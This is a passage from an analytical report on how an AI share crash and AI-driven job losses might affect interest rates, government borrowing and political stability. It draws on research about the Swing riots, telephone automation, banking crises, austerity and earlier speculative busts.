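In 2001, after the dot-com crash, the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent. It would have room for large cuts again after an AI crash, because investors seem to expect its rate to stay well above zero. The two-year Treasury yield, which roughly reflects the Fed rate investors expect over the next two years, was 4.8 percent in early December.

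Inflation makes those cuts harder to justify. It was well above the Fed's 2 percent target, partly because war in the Middle East had raised energy prices. The Fed was preparing to raise rates, and some policymakers had even suggested a rise of half a percentage point in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). Other major central banks were also raising rates.

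A severe crash would loosen this constraint, because people who have lost money buy less, which slows inflation. After the weak jobs report, investors already expected two further rate rises in 2027 instead of three. A moderate crash would be harder for the Fed to handle if it put people out of work without bringing inflation down. The Fed would then face the same dilemma that Fornaro and Wolf expect automation to cause.

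Borrowing has also become more expensive for governments. The American government paid 5.02 percent to borrow for ten years in early December, so a $1 trillion rescue would cost it about $50 billion a year in interest. In 2020, when it could borrow at less than 1 percent, the same rescue would have cost under $10 billion a year. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that long-term government bond yields in Europe have reached their highest level in two decades and that the ECB expects them to keep rising. Several governments were already under pressure to cut their deficits before any AI crash.

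High yields also weaken banks. When yields rise, older bonds that pay less interest lose value, and the Fed found that American banks still had large losses of this kind. These losses need not matter if a bank keeps its bonds until the government repays them. But Silicon Valley Bank had to sell its bonds in 2023 to pay depositors, and the losses it revealed helped start the run.

Investors usually buy government bonds when shares crash, which lowers yields and makes a rescue cheaper. That happened on a small scale on 4 December, when the ten-year yield fell from 5.08 percent. It might not happen in a crisis if investors also doubted that governments could control their debts. The ECB is concerned that investors who use borrowed money and react quickly to news now hold more government bonds, because these investors could be forced to sell at the same time as everyone else.

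Emergency lending depends less on inflation and bond yields. A central bank can lend to a solvent bank for a few months while keeping its main interest rate high, as the Fed did in 2023, and deposit guarantees cost little if they stop people withdrawing their money. But these tools exist mainly for banks. Private credit funds have no insured depositors and no regular right to borrow from the central bank, so the authorities would have to create a new programme for them during the crisis, or lend to banks and hope the banks kept lending to the funds.

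## Unrest during earlier technological transitions

Layoffs and crashes destabilise a country only if people respond to them politically, and earlier technological transitions give some idea of when they do. Labour-saving technology helped cause a wave of riots across England in the 1830s, but machines replaced almost all the workers in some other occupations without comparable disorder. The rioters generally had no vote and little other work to turn to.

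### The Captain Swing riots

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began attacking threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Within two years, more than 3,000 riots had broken out across 45 counties. Rioters burned farm buildings, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent farmers threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an imaginary leader. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes the riots as the largest wave of unrest in English history. The army put them down, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only 19.

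Labourers had always threshed by hand, mostly in winter, when farms had little other work. Threshing provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine raised each worker's output about fivefold, and farmers could give the remaining work to women and boys. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in places that had the machines, while summer unemployment was no different.

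Nobody kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched almost 119,000 issues of regional newspapers from 1800 to mid-1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines from the Board of Agriculture's surveys, and took their data on the riots from a database that historians had built from court records and newspapers. Across the 9,674 parishes in their data, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

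### Using soil to test for cause and effect

That difference doesn't prove that machines caused riots, because something else about a parish, such as large farms with many hired labourers, could have encouraged both. Farmers who expected trouble may also have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. The machine records have large gaps too. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them.

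Caprettini and Voth get around these problems with an instrument, something that affected how many machines farmers bought but had no other influence on rioting. They use the share of a parish's land with heavy, clay-rich soil. In Britain this soil held water and was hard to work, so farmers grew less wheat on it. Early machines could thresh wheat profitably, but not oats or barley. Parishes with more heavy soil therefore had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to the labourers' anger.

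After adjusting for differences such as population density, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

Soil did not predict unrest in the decades before 1830, which suggests that parishes with light soil were not generally more rebellious. The method could still give a wrong result if something else hurt wheat-growing parishes specifically in 1830, such as that year's poor harvest.

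The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is probably too high. With about 600 machines in the data, it implies more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 occurred. The margin of error is wide, and its low end is about three riots per machine, or 1,900 in total. A direct comparison of parishes, without the soil method, gives fewer than 0.4 riots per machine. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how many they caused.

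Joel Mokyr and two other economic historians argued in 2015 that workers' fear of machines was a much smaller cause of England's Swing riots of 1830 than people usually think. Wages were already low, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached England that summer. In *Rage against the machines*, a 2018 policy brief on an earlier version of their study, Caprettini and Voth ask why, in that case, the rioters demanded that farmers destroy the machines and broke them when the farmers refused.

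Both sides could be partly right. Farmers began buying threshing machines faster around 1810, so some labourers had lived with them for up to twenty years before a bad harvest and news from abroad helped set off the riots. Workers may tolerate displacement for a long time and revolt only when something else goes wrong.

### Other jobs, common land and poor relief

Machines were less likely to lead to riots near a manufacturing town. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half, within 74 kilometres, as in the farther half. A labourer near Blackburn who lost his winter threshing work could look for a job in the town, but one in rural Wiltshire had few alternatives. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a bad situation "exit" and protesting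 about it "voice", and people who can leave have less need to protest.

Enclosure had the opposite effect. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. They had fenced off commons where labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Families that had lost their grazing depended almost entirely on wages, so losing threshing work as well hurt them more.

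The 2018 brief adds that the link was weaker in parishes that gave more generous relief to the poor. Caprettini and Voth call all three results suggestive. These results are less certain than the main finding because the soil method does not work well on smaller groups of parishes.

### The Luddites

The Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816, are more famous than the Swing rioters, but the role of new technology in their revolt is less clear. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire were fighting machines that did their job. Around Nottingham, however, Luddites smashed knitting frames, which had been invented in the sixteenth century. The knitters mainly complained that employers were using the frames to make shoddy stockings and paying low wages. War with France had also damaged trade and raised food prices.

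Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Because trade unions were illegal and few of the workers could vote, they had hardly any lawful way to bargain over how employers used machines.

The Luddites and the Swing rioters both reached the level of political violence on the scale of instability, but neither came close to bringing down the state. Research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck suggests that fear of further disorder after the Swing riots helped the 1832 Reform Act pass, which extended the vote to more middle-class men. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

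### Engels' pause

Machines can also cause discontent more slowly, if wages lag behind output for decades. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named one such period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen calculates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

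Allen argues that wages lagged behind output at first because new technology made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Wages rose in line with output once owners had built up enough capital to use the new technology fully, which in Britain took longer than most people's working lives. Fornaro and Wolf's model of an AI boom works in a similar way, with workers losing at first and gaining later.

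Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this account. He recalculates the rise in output per worker as 39 percent, not 46, and notes that real wages rose by 18 percent on Allen's own measure of living costs. Other researchers put wage growth over the same period at 35 or 46.5 percent, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data.

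The bigger disagreement is about who gained. Allen estimates that workers' share of national income fell from 55.8 percent around 1800 to 44.4 percent around 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose from 55.8 to 60.2 percent. They differ mainly because Allen compares wages with the prices of things workers bought, such as food, while Crafts uses the prices of what Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper. Crafts's comparison is the right one for measuring workers' share of national income, but the price data for it were not available when Allen wrote. On Crafts's figures, profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents, not wages.

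Crafts's correction makes the period a poor precedent for a collapse in the labour share, but the pause in living standards remains. On the figures he uses, average earnings bought only about 14 percent more in 1830 than in 1770. He considers even this small rise a good outcome, because such fast population growth would have lowered wages in earlier times.

Some workers also lost far more than averages show. Handloom weavers did well at first because spinning machines made yarn cheap (Stone Center, 2026). Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, although wartime inflation offset some of the gain. Then the power loom mechanised weaving. By 1830 their pay was back at 75 pence, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The economist David Ricardo had expected machines to help workers. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu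 and Johnson (2024) think he probably changed his mind because of what happened in the textile industry.

Most of the weavers' protests were about pay and political rights. Thousands went on strike around Manchester in 1808 after Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them. Many weavers were at the 1819 rally for parliamentary reform at Peterloo, where cavalry attacked the crowd. It is hard to say how much of the weavers' anger was due to machines, since food prices and unemployment after the war with France also contributed.

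### The telephone operators

American telephone operators lost their work to machines much more peacefully. In the early 1920s, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almost all the operators were young white women. Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies introduced dial telephones, which let customers connect local calls themselves, in cities that held more than half of the country's urban population.

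Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched to dial telephone service before 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. The switch took only a few minutes, and afterwards the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated about 2 percent of all jobs held by young white American-born women in those cities.

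To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. Family trees that amateur genealogists had put online let them trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared operators in cities that had switched with operators elsewhere, and with similar women in other jobs who lived nearby.

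Telephone operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women still working, the former operators were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

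The next cohort of young women did better. Their employment rate did not fall, as more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Much of the growth in secretarial work was reinstatement, in industries that had not employed secretaries in the same city before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, for example. However, the youngest women tended to end up in lower-paid restaurant work. The estimates are also imprecise, because operators were such a small part of the workforce that Feigenbaum and Gross can't firmly rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

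The recovery also depended on the wider economy. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, employment of young women did fall after the switch. The same could happen with AI if, as Gopinath expects, many automation layoffs come during a recession.

Feigenbaum and Gross study jobs rather than protest, but there is no record of operators rioting against the dial telephone. Operators had shown they could organise in 1919, when their strike over pay shut down telephone service across much of New England, but company-run unions replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s.

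Telephone companies could also avoid many dismissals. They usually spent two or three years preparing for a switch, and up to 40 percent of operators left each year. At that rate, only about a third of an exchange's operators would remain after two years, so managers could shrink the workforce by hiring temporary replacements or none at all.

### What separated the riots from the quiet transitions

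The three best-documented groups of workers faced quite different conditions.

| Condition | Farm labourers, 1830 | Handloom weavers, 1805 to 1850 | Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Machines spread for decades, faster after 1810 | Pay fell by nearly three-quarters in 25 years | Minutes in each city, about 60 years nationally |
| Location | Concentrated in the wheat-growing south and east | Concentrated in textile districts such as Lancashire | Spread across the country |
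| Other work | Very little in winter | Factory work, often for women and children | Growing office and restaurant work |
| Public relief | Parish relief, under strain | Parish relief, under strain | Almost none before the late 1930s |
| Right to vote | No | Very few | Yes, from 1920 for those old enough |

The speed of a technological transition can be hard to judge. Caprettini and Voth cite telephone operators as an example of gradual change, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross call the job's disappearance unusually abrupt. Both descriptions fit, because each city switched to automation overnight but the whole network took decades. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) trace the technology back to the 1880s and examine why AT&T took nearly a century to automate fully. The political effect probably depends mostly on how many people lose their jobs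 in the same place at the same time.

Geographic concentration makes it easier for people to protest together. The Swing riots were more frequent in densely populated parishes and in those nearer Elham, the Kent village where they began. Telephone operators, by contrast, lost their jobs at different times in different places, and those in one city might keep theirs ten years longer than those in the next. Lawrence, Massachusetts, closed its switchboards in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did so only in 1939.

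Access to other work is the best-supported explanation, since it fits both the contrast between England and America and the differences within England. Relief for the poor probably helps, but it can't be essential, because American operators stayed calm with almost no public aid. Many of them lived with parents or other relatives who could support them for a while.

The effect of the right to vote is the hardest to isolate. Operators over 21 could vote and farm labourers could not, but the two groups also differed in age, sex, country and century. Voting gives people another way to express anger, so it may lead to fewer burned barns and more support for new parties, which research on industrial robots has examined. Voting can also affect who benefits from a technology. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which summarises Acemoglu and Johnson's work, argues that workers will need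 political and bargaining power to secure a share of the gains from AI.

Citizens of rich countries today can vote and have far more public support than a labourer in 1830, which makes machine-breaking on that scale less likely. But an AI system can reach offices in every city in the same week, and office jobs are concentrated in large cities, both of which make unrest more likely. None of the three cases began with an investment bust, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a crash in AI shares.

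### Two arguments about whether AI is different

Optimists often argue that technology has always created enough new jobs, and this is largely right about total employment over the long run. While handloom weavers were losing their livelihoods, the number of lower-middle-class families in England and Wales rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, according to figures Crafts cites. Clerks, shopkeepers and others in new or growing occupations became a larger share of the population.

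But the new jobs often went to people other than those who had lost work, in different places or years later. Few weavers in their fifties became clerks. Older telephone operators also did badly, while younger women found other work. People riot or change their vote during the transition, so politics may not stay calm even if employment recovers within a generation.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that technological unemployment had returned and that "this time it will not retreat". Since then, the number of Americans with jobs has risen from about 100 million to more than 160 million. That record is a good reason to be sceptical of confident predictions of mass unemployment. But Leontief was writing about much less capable machines, and pessimists argue that AI is different because it can do many kinds of office work at once.

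The argument about AI's breadth is still serious. Dial telephones automated connecting calls but not typing letters, so a young woman who would have been an operator could become a secretary instead. AI can answer telephones, write letters and take patient notes. If it displaced operators, secretaries and sales staff together, many of them would lose the option of moving to other work, which seems to have kept English parishes near factories calm.

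They could still look for work in hospitals, restaurants or building sites, which AI affects less. But new jobs have to suit the people who need them. Feigenbaum and Gross find that young women's employment held up less well in manufacturing cities, perhaps because factories there mostly hired men. Similarly, a shortage of electricians is little help to a 55-year-old accountant who can't spend several years retraining.

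However, the breadth of AI's abilities does not determine how fast employers use them. Feigenbaum and Gross expected most modern automation to take longer than the loss of telephone operators' jobs, giving young people time to choose other careers. They published this forecast in early 2024, before AI agents could do long office tasks on their own, so it now looks less secure.

The American job figures so far most resemble the experience of the operators' younger successors, because mainly young people are missing out on jobs exposed to AI. The payroll data do not yet show experienced workers losing their careers, which is the most worrying part of the operators' story.

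### The transitions that historians miss

Historians are more likely to write about riots than about an occupation that disappears quietly, which makes unrest look more common than it is. Caprettini and Voth call unrest caused by technological unemployment "a rare event". Within England they avoid the problem by including the 86 percent of parishes that had no unrest, but they chose to study the largest wave of riots in the country's history.

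Some enormous transitions were quiet. About two-fifths of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent today. Tractors and other machines took over much of the work of those who left, yet nothing like the barn burning of the Swing riots happened in most of the country. But the change took a century, and factories and offices were hiring. To estimate the risk fairly, researchers would need to list every occupation that lost, say, half its jobs within ten years before checking which losses were followed by unrest.

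The historical record can also understate the danger, because employers who expected a revolt sometimes kept the old methods. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many labourers to employ that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough. Caprettini and Voth's 2017 working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that farmers in areas affected by the Swing riots were slower to adopt new technology for decades afterwards. Some of the transitions most likely to cause riots may therefore have been delayed until they were safer, or may never have happened.

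## Politics after earlier financial crashes

Financial history is a better guide than those transitions to how people react to a crash. Far-right parties have usually gained votes after banking crises, and governments have lost support. Two technology busts, in British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in 2000, did less political damage, probably because shareholders bore most of the losses.

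### Elections after banking crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) matches the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 financial crises. It counts only systemic banking crises, so a stock market crash doesn't qualify on its own.

Banking crises usually come with recessions, and any recession might upset voters. Funke and colleagues therefore compared three types of downturn: recessions with a banking crisis, ordinary recessions, and unusually deep recessions without a banking crisis. They measured the change in the far-right vote one year, two years and so on after the economy's pre-recession peak, adjusting for economic growth and inflation. Their data on far-right parties begin in 1919.

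After banking crises, the far-right vote rose by an average of about 30 percent within five years, so a party with 10 percent of the vote would end up with about 13 percent. Far-left parties made no comparable gains. "Far right" here covers parties ranging from the Nazis to populists such as the UK Independence Party, and populists have made most of the gains since the Second World War. Some parties did far better than average. Norway's Progress Party, for example, rose from 3.7 percent in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989, after a banking crisis in 1987.

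The table shows the estimated rise in the far-right vote five years after each type of downturn began. (The figures are changes in logarithms, which slightly understate large percentage rises.)

| Type of downturn | 1919 to 1938 | 1950 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession with a banking crisis | 38 percent | 36 percent |
| Ordinary recession | 22 percent | 9 percent, possibly zero |
| Deep recession without a banking crisis | 26 percent | 29 percent, possibly zero |

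Since 1950, the far right has clearly gained more after banking crises than after ordinary recessions. This contrast was weaker between the world wars, when the far right also gained after recessions without a banking crisis.

The last row matters most for AI displacement, because mass layoffs could cause a severe slump without bringing down any banks. Funke and colleagues conclude that such slumps have milder political effects, but the evidence for this is thin. In the first four years after the deep recessions since 1950, the far-right vote hardly changed. In the fifth year the estimated rise is 29 percent, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall or a much bigger rise. Voters did rally behind their governments for a while during these recessions, whereas governments lost support after banking crises.

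Loss of support after a financial crisis makes governing harder. In the years after banking crises since 1950, governing parties' share of the vote was about 4.4 percentage points below its usual level of around 50 percent, which can easily deprive a coalition of its majority. Parliaments also gained about one extra party. There was no such pattern before the Second World War.

The consequences for stability look modest. Funke and colleagues estimate that a 4.4-point loss in a government's vote share is associated with about one extra major crisis every ten years. A major crisis here means one that threatens to bring down the regime.

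Street protest also increases after banking crises. The average country had about 1.2 general strikes, riots and large anti-government demonstrations a year in the five years before a crisis, and just under three a year in the five years after. Riots increased after the crises of the 1920s and 1930s, but after crises since 1950, demonstrations have increased without a noticeable rise in riots. Modern banking crises in rich countries have typically led to anti-establishment votes and mass protest, but not to more severe forms of instability.

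### How long the effects last

Most of these changes fade within a decade, according to Funke and colleagues. The far-right gains peak around the fifth year, and after the eighth they are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. New parties take longest to disappear. Sweden's New Democracy, an extreme case, won 25 seats in 1991, shortly after a banking crisis, and lost all of them in 1994.

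"Fade" may overstate the decline, though. Ten years after a crisis, the best estimate of the far-right gain is still as high as 20 percent in some periods, more than half of the peak, but it is too imprecise to rule out zero.

The data also stop in 2014, so they can't show what happened ten years after 2008. Far-right parties in several countries have done better since then than in the first years after the crisis. Alternative for Germany, which came second in the 2025 election, did not exist in 2008. The arrival of more than a million refugees in Europe in 2015 could also explain some of these gains, so they don't prove that the financial crisis was still affecting voters. But the claim that the effects are temporary has never been properly tested on the 2008 crisis, the largest banking crisis since the 1930s.

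A temporary rise in a party's vote can also have lasting effects. The Nazi share of the vote had already fallen from 37 to 33 percent when President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933.

### A failed bank and the Nazi vote

It is hard to show by comparing countries that banking crises cause people to vote for the far right, because a country with reckless banks may have other problems that anger voters. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Financial crises and political radicalization*, avoid some of this difficulty by comparing cities within Germany.

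Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931 after the textile company Nordwolle defaulted. Danatbank had lent Nordwolle the equivalent of 80 percent of its own capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from other banks too, and all banks closed for three weeks.

Doerr and colleagues searched a directory of 5,610 German companies to find each one's bank. They counted a city as exposed if Danatbank had a branch there or did business with an above-average share of the city's companies, weighted by assets. Of the 209 cities in their data, 46 percent were exposed. Between 1928 and 1934, incomes in the average city fell by about 14 percent, and in exposed cities they fell by nearly 8 percentage points more.

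The Nazi vote share rose by up to 2.9 percentage points more in exposed cities than elsewhere between September 1930 and July 1932. Nazi support had not been growing faster in exposed cities before the bank failed, which makes it more likely that the failure caused the difference. The difference also appears among cities in the same state or province, so it can't be explained by differences in state governments' budget cuts.

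The failure accounted for a small part of the Nazis' rise. The average city swung towards them by about 17 points. If the failure added 2.9 points in 46 percent of cities, it contributed about 1.3 points of that average swing, or roughly 8 percent. Its contribution may well be larger, because the bank closures frightened people everywhere and a comparison between cities can't measure a nationwide effect. But the party's share of the vote had already risen from 2.8 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930, before the banking crisis.

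Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and did similar economic damage to the cities that depended on it, but without the same surge in Nazi votes. Doerr and colleagues think this was because Nazi newspapers personally blamed the crisis on Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish. In cities with a history of anti-Semitism, exposure to Danatbank added about 6 percentage points to the Nazi vote, twice the overall effect. The political effect of hardship therefore also depended heavily on whether a party could blame it on someone voters were already prepared to hate.

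### Hungarian mortgages in Swiss francs

Hungary's crisis is a more recent test, and it affected households by increasing their debts. From 2000 the government subsidised mortgages in forints, the national currency. When it cut the subsidy in 2004, banks began offering cheaper loans in Swiss francs, and by September 2008 about two-thirds of household debt was in foreign currency. The forint then fell 23 percent against the franc before the April 2010 election, so a family that had owed 5 million forints' worth of francs now owed more than 6 million.

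In Hungary, support for the far right, mainly a party called Jobbik, rose from 2.6 percent in 2006 to 17 percent in 2010. In *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020) used election results and credit records for each postal district to compare places where a large share of loans was in foreign currency with places where more people had borrowed in forints. Much of the difference in borrowing depended on when people had taken out their loans. Mortgages from before 2004 were usually subsidised forint loans, and later ones were usually in Swiss francs.

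An unexpected rise in debt equal to 10 percent of income increased the far-right vote by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Overall, the currency shock explains about 3 points, or one-fifth, of the far right's rise.

Jobbik gained these votes partly by promising debt relief to people with foreign-currency loans, while the other parties were vague or ignored them. When more of those loans went into default in a district, the far-right vote rose. Defaults on forint loans had no such effect, although those families were presumably just as desperate. Districts with more foreign-currency debt also didn't vote more heavily against accepting migrants in a 2016 referendum, so debt doesn't seem to have made people more hostile to foreigners in general.

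Unlike the average effect in *Going to Extremes*, this one lasted through several elections. Jobbik also influenced Hungary without ever joining the government. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won in 2010, passed several of the debt relief measures that Jobbik had proposed, and copied other Jobbik policies. Gyöngyösi and Verner argue that this turn towards populism eventually eroded the country's democratic institutions. Averages of far-right vote shares don't capture this kind of change, because they exclude established parties that adopt the far right's programme.

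Commentators and political scientists still disagree about how much the 2008 crisis contributed to populism generally. Some commentators dismiss the link as a coincidence, and some political scientists put more weight on a cultural backlash against progressive values. Cas Mudde, who studies the far right, complains that people rarely define "crisis" and simply invoke it whenever a populist party does well. That complaint does not apply to the German and Hungarian studies, which each measure a precise financial shock. But their results partly support the sceptics, because the local effect of the shock explains only a fifth or less of the far right's gains in both countries.

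### Budget cuts

Recessions and bank rescues increase government deficits, and some of the political damage comes later, when governments cut spending to reduce them.

Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. In years when spending rose, the average country had fewer than 1.4 of these incidents. Small cuts made no difference. When governments cut spending by more than 3 percent of GDP in a year, the average was 2.7, and with cuts of 5 percent or more it was about four. The extra incidents were mainly general strikes, riots and demonstrations. Tax rises had little or no effect.

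Spending cuts mattered more than the recession itself. If the economy shrinks by 2 percent and the government cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP, Ponticelli and Voth predict 0.11 incidents for every 10 million people. The prediction rises to 0.27 if the economy instead shrinks by 10 percent, and to 0.72 if the government instead cuts spending by 10 percent of GDP.

Governments may avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would hide some of the effect. Ponticelli and Voth therefore also use an instrument, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil. They look at the cuts that neighbouring countries' earlier budgets would predict, since governments tend to copy their neighbours. With this method, a cut of 2.5 percent of GDP adds 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the simpler comparison. For a country of 60 million, that means ten extra incidents a year rather than one. The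 larger figure is hard to believe when the average for all countries and years is only about 1.5 incidents, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

The link appears only in democracies, perhaps because autocratic governments suppress protest before it starts.

Cuts can also change votes without causing disorder. After 2010, the British government cut welfare benefits and grants to local councils, and district-level spending per person fell by 23 percent between 2010 and 2015. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2018) compared districts that lost different amounts. According to a University of Warwick briefing on the paper, the benefit cuts cost the average working-age adult £914 a year in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, and £177 in the City of London.

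Fetzer estimates that the average cut raised UKIP's share of the vote by 3.6 percentage points in the 2014 European election and by 11.6 points in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Places that voted for UKIP also tended to vote Leave, so he calculates that Leave's share could have been up to 9.5 points lower without the cuts. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so losing 2 points would have reversed the result.

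That calculation holds only if the cuts caused the change in votes. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), describes the argument as fairly convincing but notes that the hardest-hit places may have been moving towards UKIP anyway. National economic conditions could also have changed people's minds there, whether or not their own benefits were cut.

Fetzer has a partial answer, because he also followed individuals in a survey of 40,000 households. After one reform cut housing benefit for social housing tenants with a spare bedroom, those tenants became more likely to support UKIP and to say that public officials didn't care about them. This is good evidence that cuts moved some voters, but his estimate for the whole referendum involves several further steps. Fetzer called the link causal in his working paper, but "a significant association" in the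 version published in 2019.

Other research has found that governments don't usually lose elections after making cuts. The British case is compatible with that, since the Conservatives won a majority in 2015. The anger that Fetzer measured appeared as support for a smaller party, UKIP, and then as votes to leave the EU in the 2016 referendum.

Austerity is a choice, so this route is not inevitable after an AI crash. But governments' higher debts and borrowing costs make it more likely. If AI had also displaced many workers, the cuts would come just as more people needed benefits.

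### The railway mania

British railway shares doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, and promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. By the end of 1849 the shares had fallen by 64 percent (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*). The novelist Charlotte Brontë lost money and wrote that many people had been deprived "almost of their daily bread".

Railway investors' poor returns came mainly from mistaken forecasts, not fraud. Promoters had promised that a mile of track would cost about £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year, a return of 10 percent before running costs. The new lines actually cost 50 to 100 percent more and mostly brought in between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile each year, so the return was between 2.5 and 5 percent. The railways were still useful, and their total revenue rose by more than half between 1845 and 1850, but the length of track more than doubled, so each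 mile earned much less.

Odlyzko puts capital investment in the boom at 15 to 20 percent of GDP, which in today's American economy would be about $5 trillion to $6 trillion. Investors could buy shares in instalments, according to the website Railway Mania, which summarises research on the episode. This magnified their gains while prices rose, but later they had to keep paying instalments on shares that were losing value.

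Railways were only part of the reason lenders failed. As the New York Fed explains, harvests failed in England and Ireland just as the bubble began to burst. Britain had to import more food and paid for it in gold, which drained the Bank of England's reserves, so the Bank tightened credit. When food prices fell in 1847, merchants who had speculated on grain could not pay their debts, and many non-bank lenders failed in the panic that followed.

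Much of the public blamed George Hudson, the most powerful man in the railway industry. He had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders, but he hadn't caused the losses on other people's railways. Odlyzko thinks he was a convenient scapegoat because blaming him spared investors from reflecting on their own mistakes. Unlike Goldschmidt, he never became the target of a mass political movement, and he remained a member of Parliament until 1859.

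The end of the boom also cut the number of men building railways from about 250,000 in 1847 to about 60,000 in 1850. In April 1848, the Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded votes for all men, held a mass meeting in London. It ended peacefully, while revolutions broke out across much of Europe. Chartism had begun in 1838, well before the mania, and hunger and the revolution in France probably did more to revive it than losses on railway shares. Only about a fifth of men in England and Wales could vote, so election results are poor evidence of how everyone else reacted.

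### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq index fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, after investors had paid huge prices for internet companies with few customers and no profits. The broader S&P 500 fell by 49 percent. American unemployment rose from about 4 percent to a peak of 6.3 percent in 2003, a painful but not extraordinary increase.

Telephone companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. One of the largest, WorldCom, went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt. Bondholders and banks lost money, but the banks had enough capital to absorb their losses. Fewer than 30 American banks failed between 2000 and 2003, compared with 465 between 2008 and 2012.

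The political reaction to the dot-com crash was mostly a demand for honest accounting. The telecoms company WorldCom and the energy company Enron had both lied about their profits, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives personally responsible for their companies' accounts. No significant new party or protest movement grew out of the crash, and President Bush's party gained seats in the congressional elections that November.

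But those elections are a poor test, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led many Americans to rally behind their government. European elections are also hard to interpret. In 2002, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the final round of the French presidential election, and a new anti-immigration party came second in the Netherlands. Both campaigned mainly on immigration and crime, and few people have attributed their success to the crash in technology shares.

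### Whether an AI crash would resemble 2000 or 2008

The size of a fall in share prices is a poor predictor of its political consequences. The S&P 500 lost about half its value in the dot-com crash and 57 percent in the 2008 crisis, but the consequences were very different.

| | Railway mania | Dot-com crash | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | 64 percent (railways) | 49 percent (S&P 500) | 57 percent (S&P 500) |
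| Failures among lenders | Many in 1847, partly because of grain losses | Few | Systemic banking crisis in many countries |
| Peak American unemployment | Not applicable | 6.3 percent | 10.0 percent |
| Political aftermath | Anger at Hudson, Chartist protest with older causes | New accounting law | Tea Party and Occupy movements, new parties in Europe |

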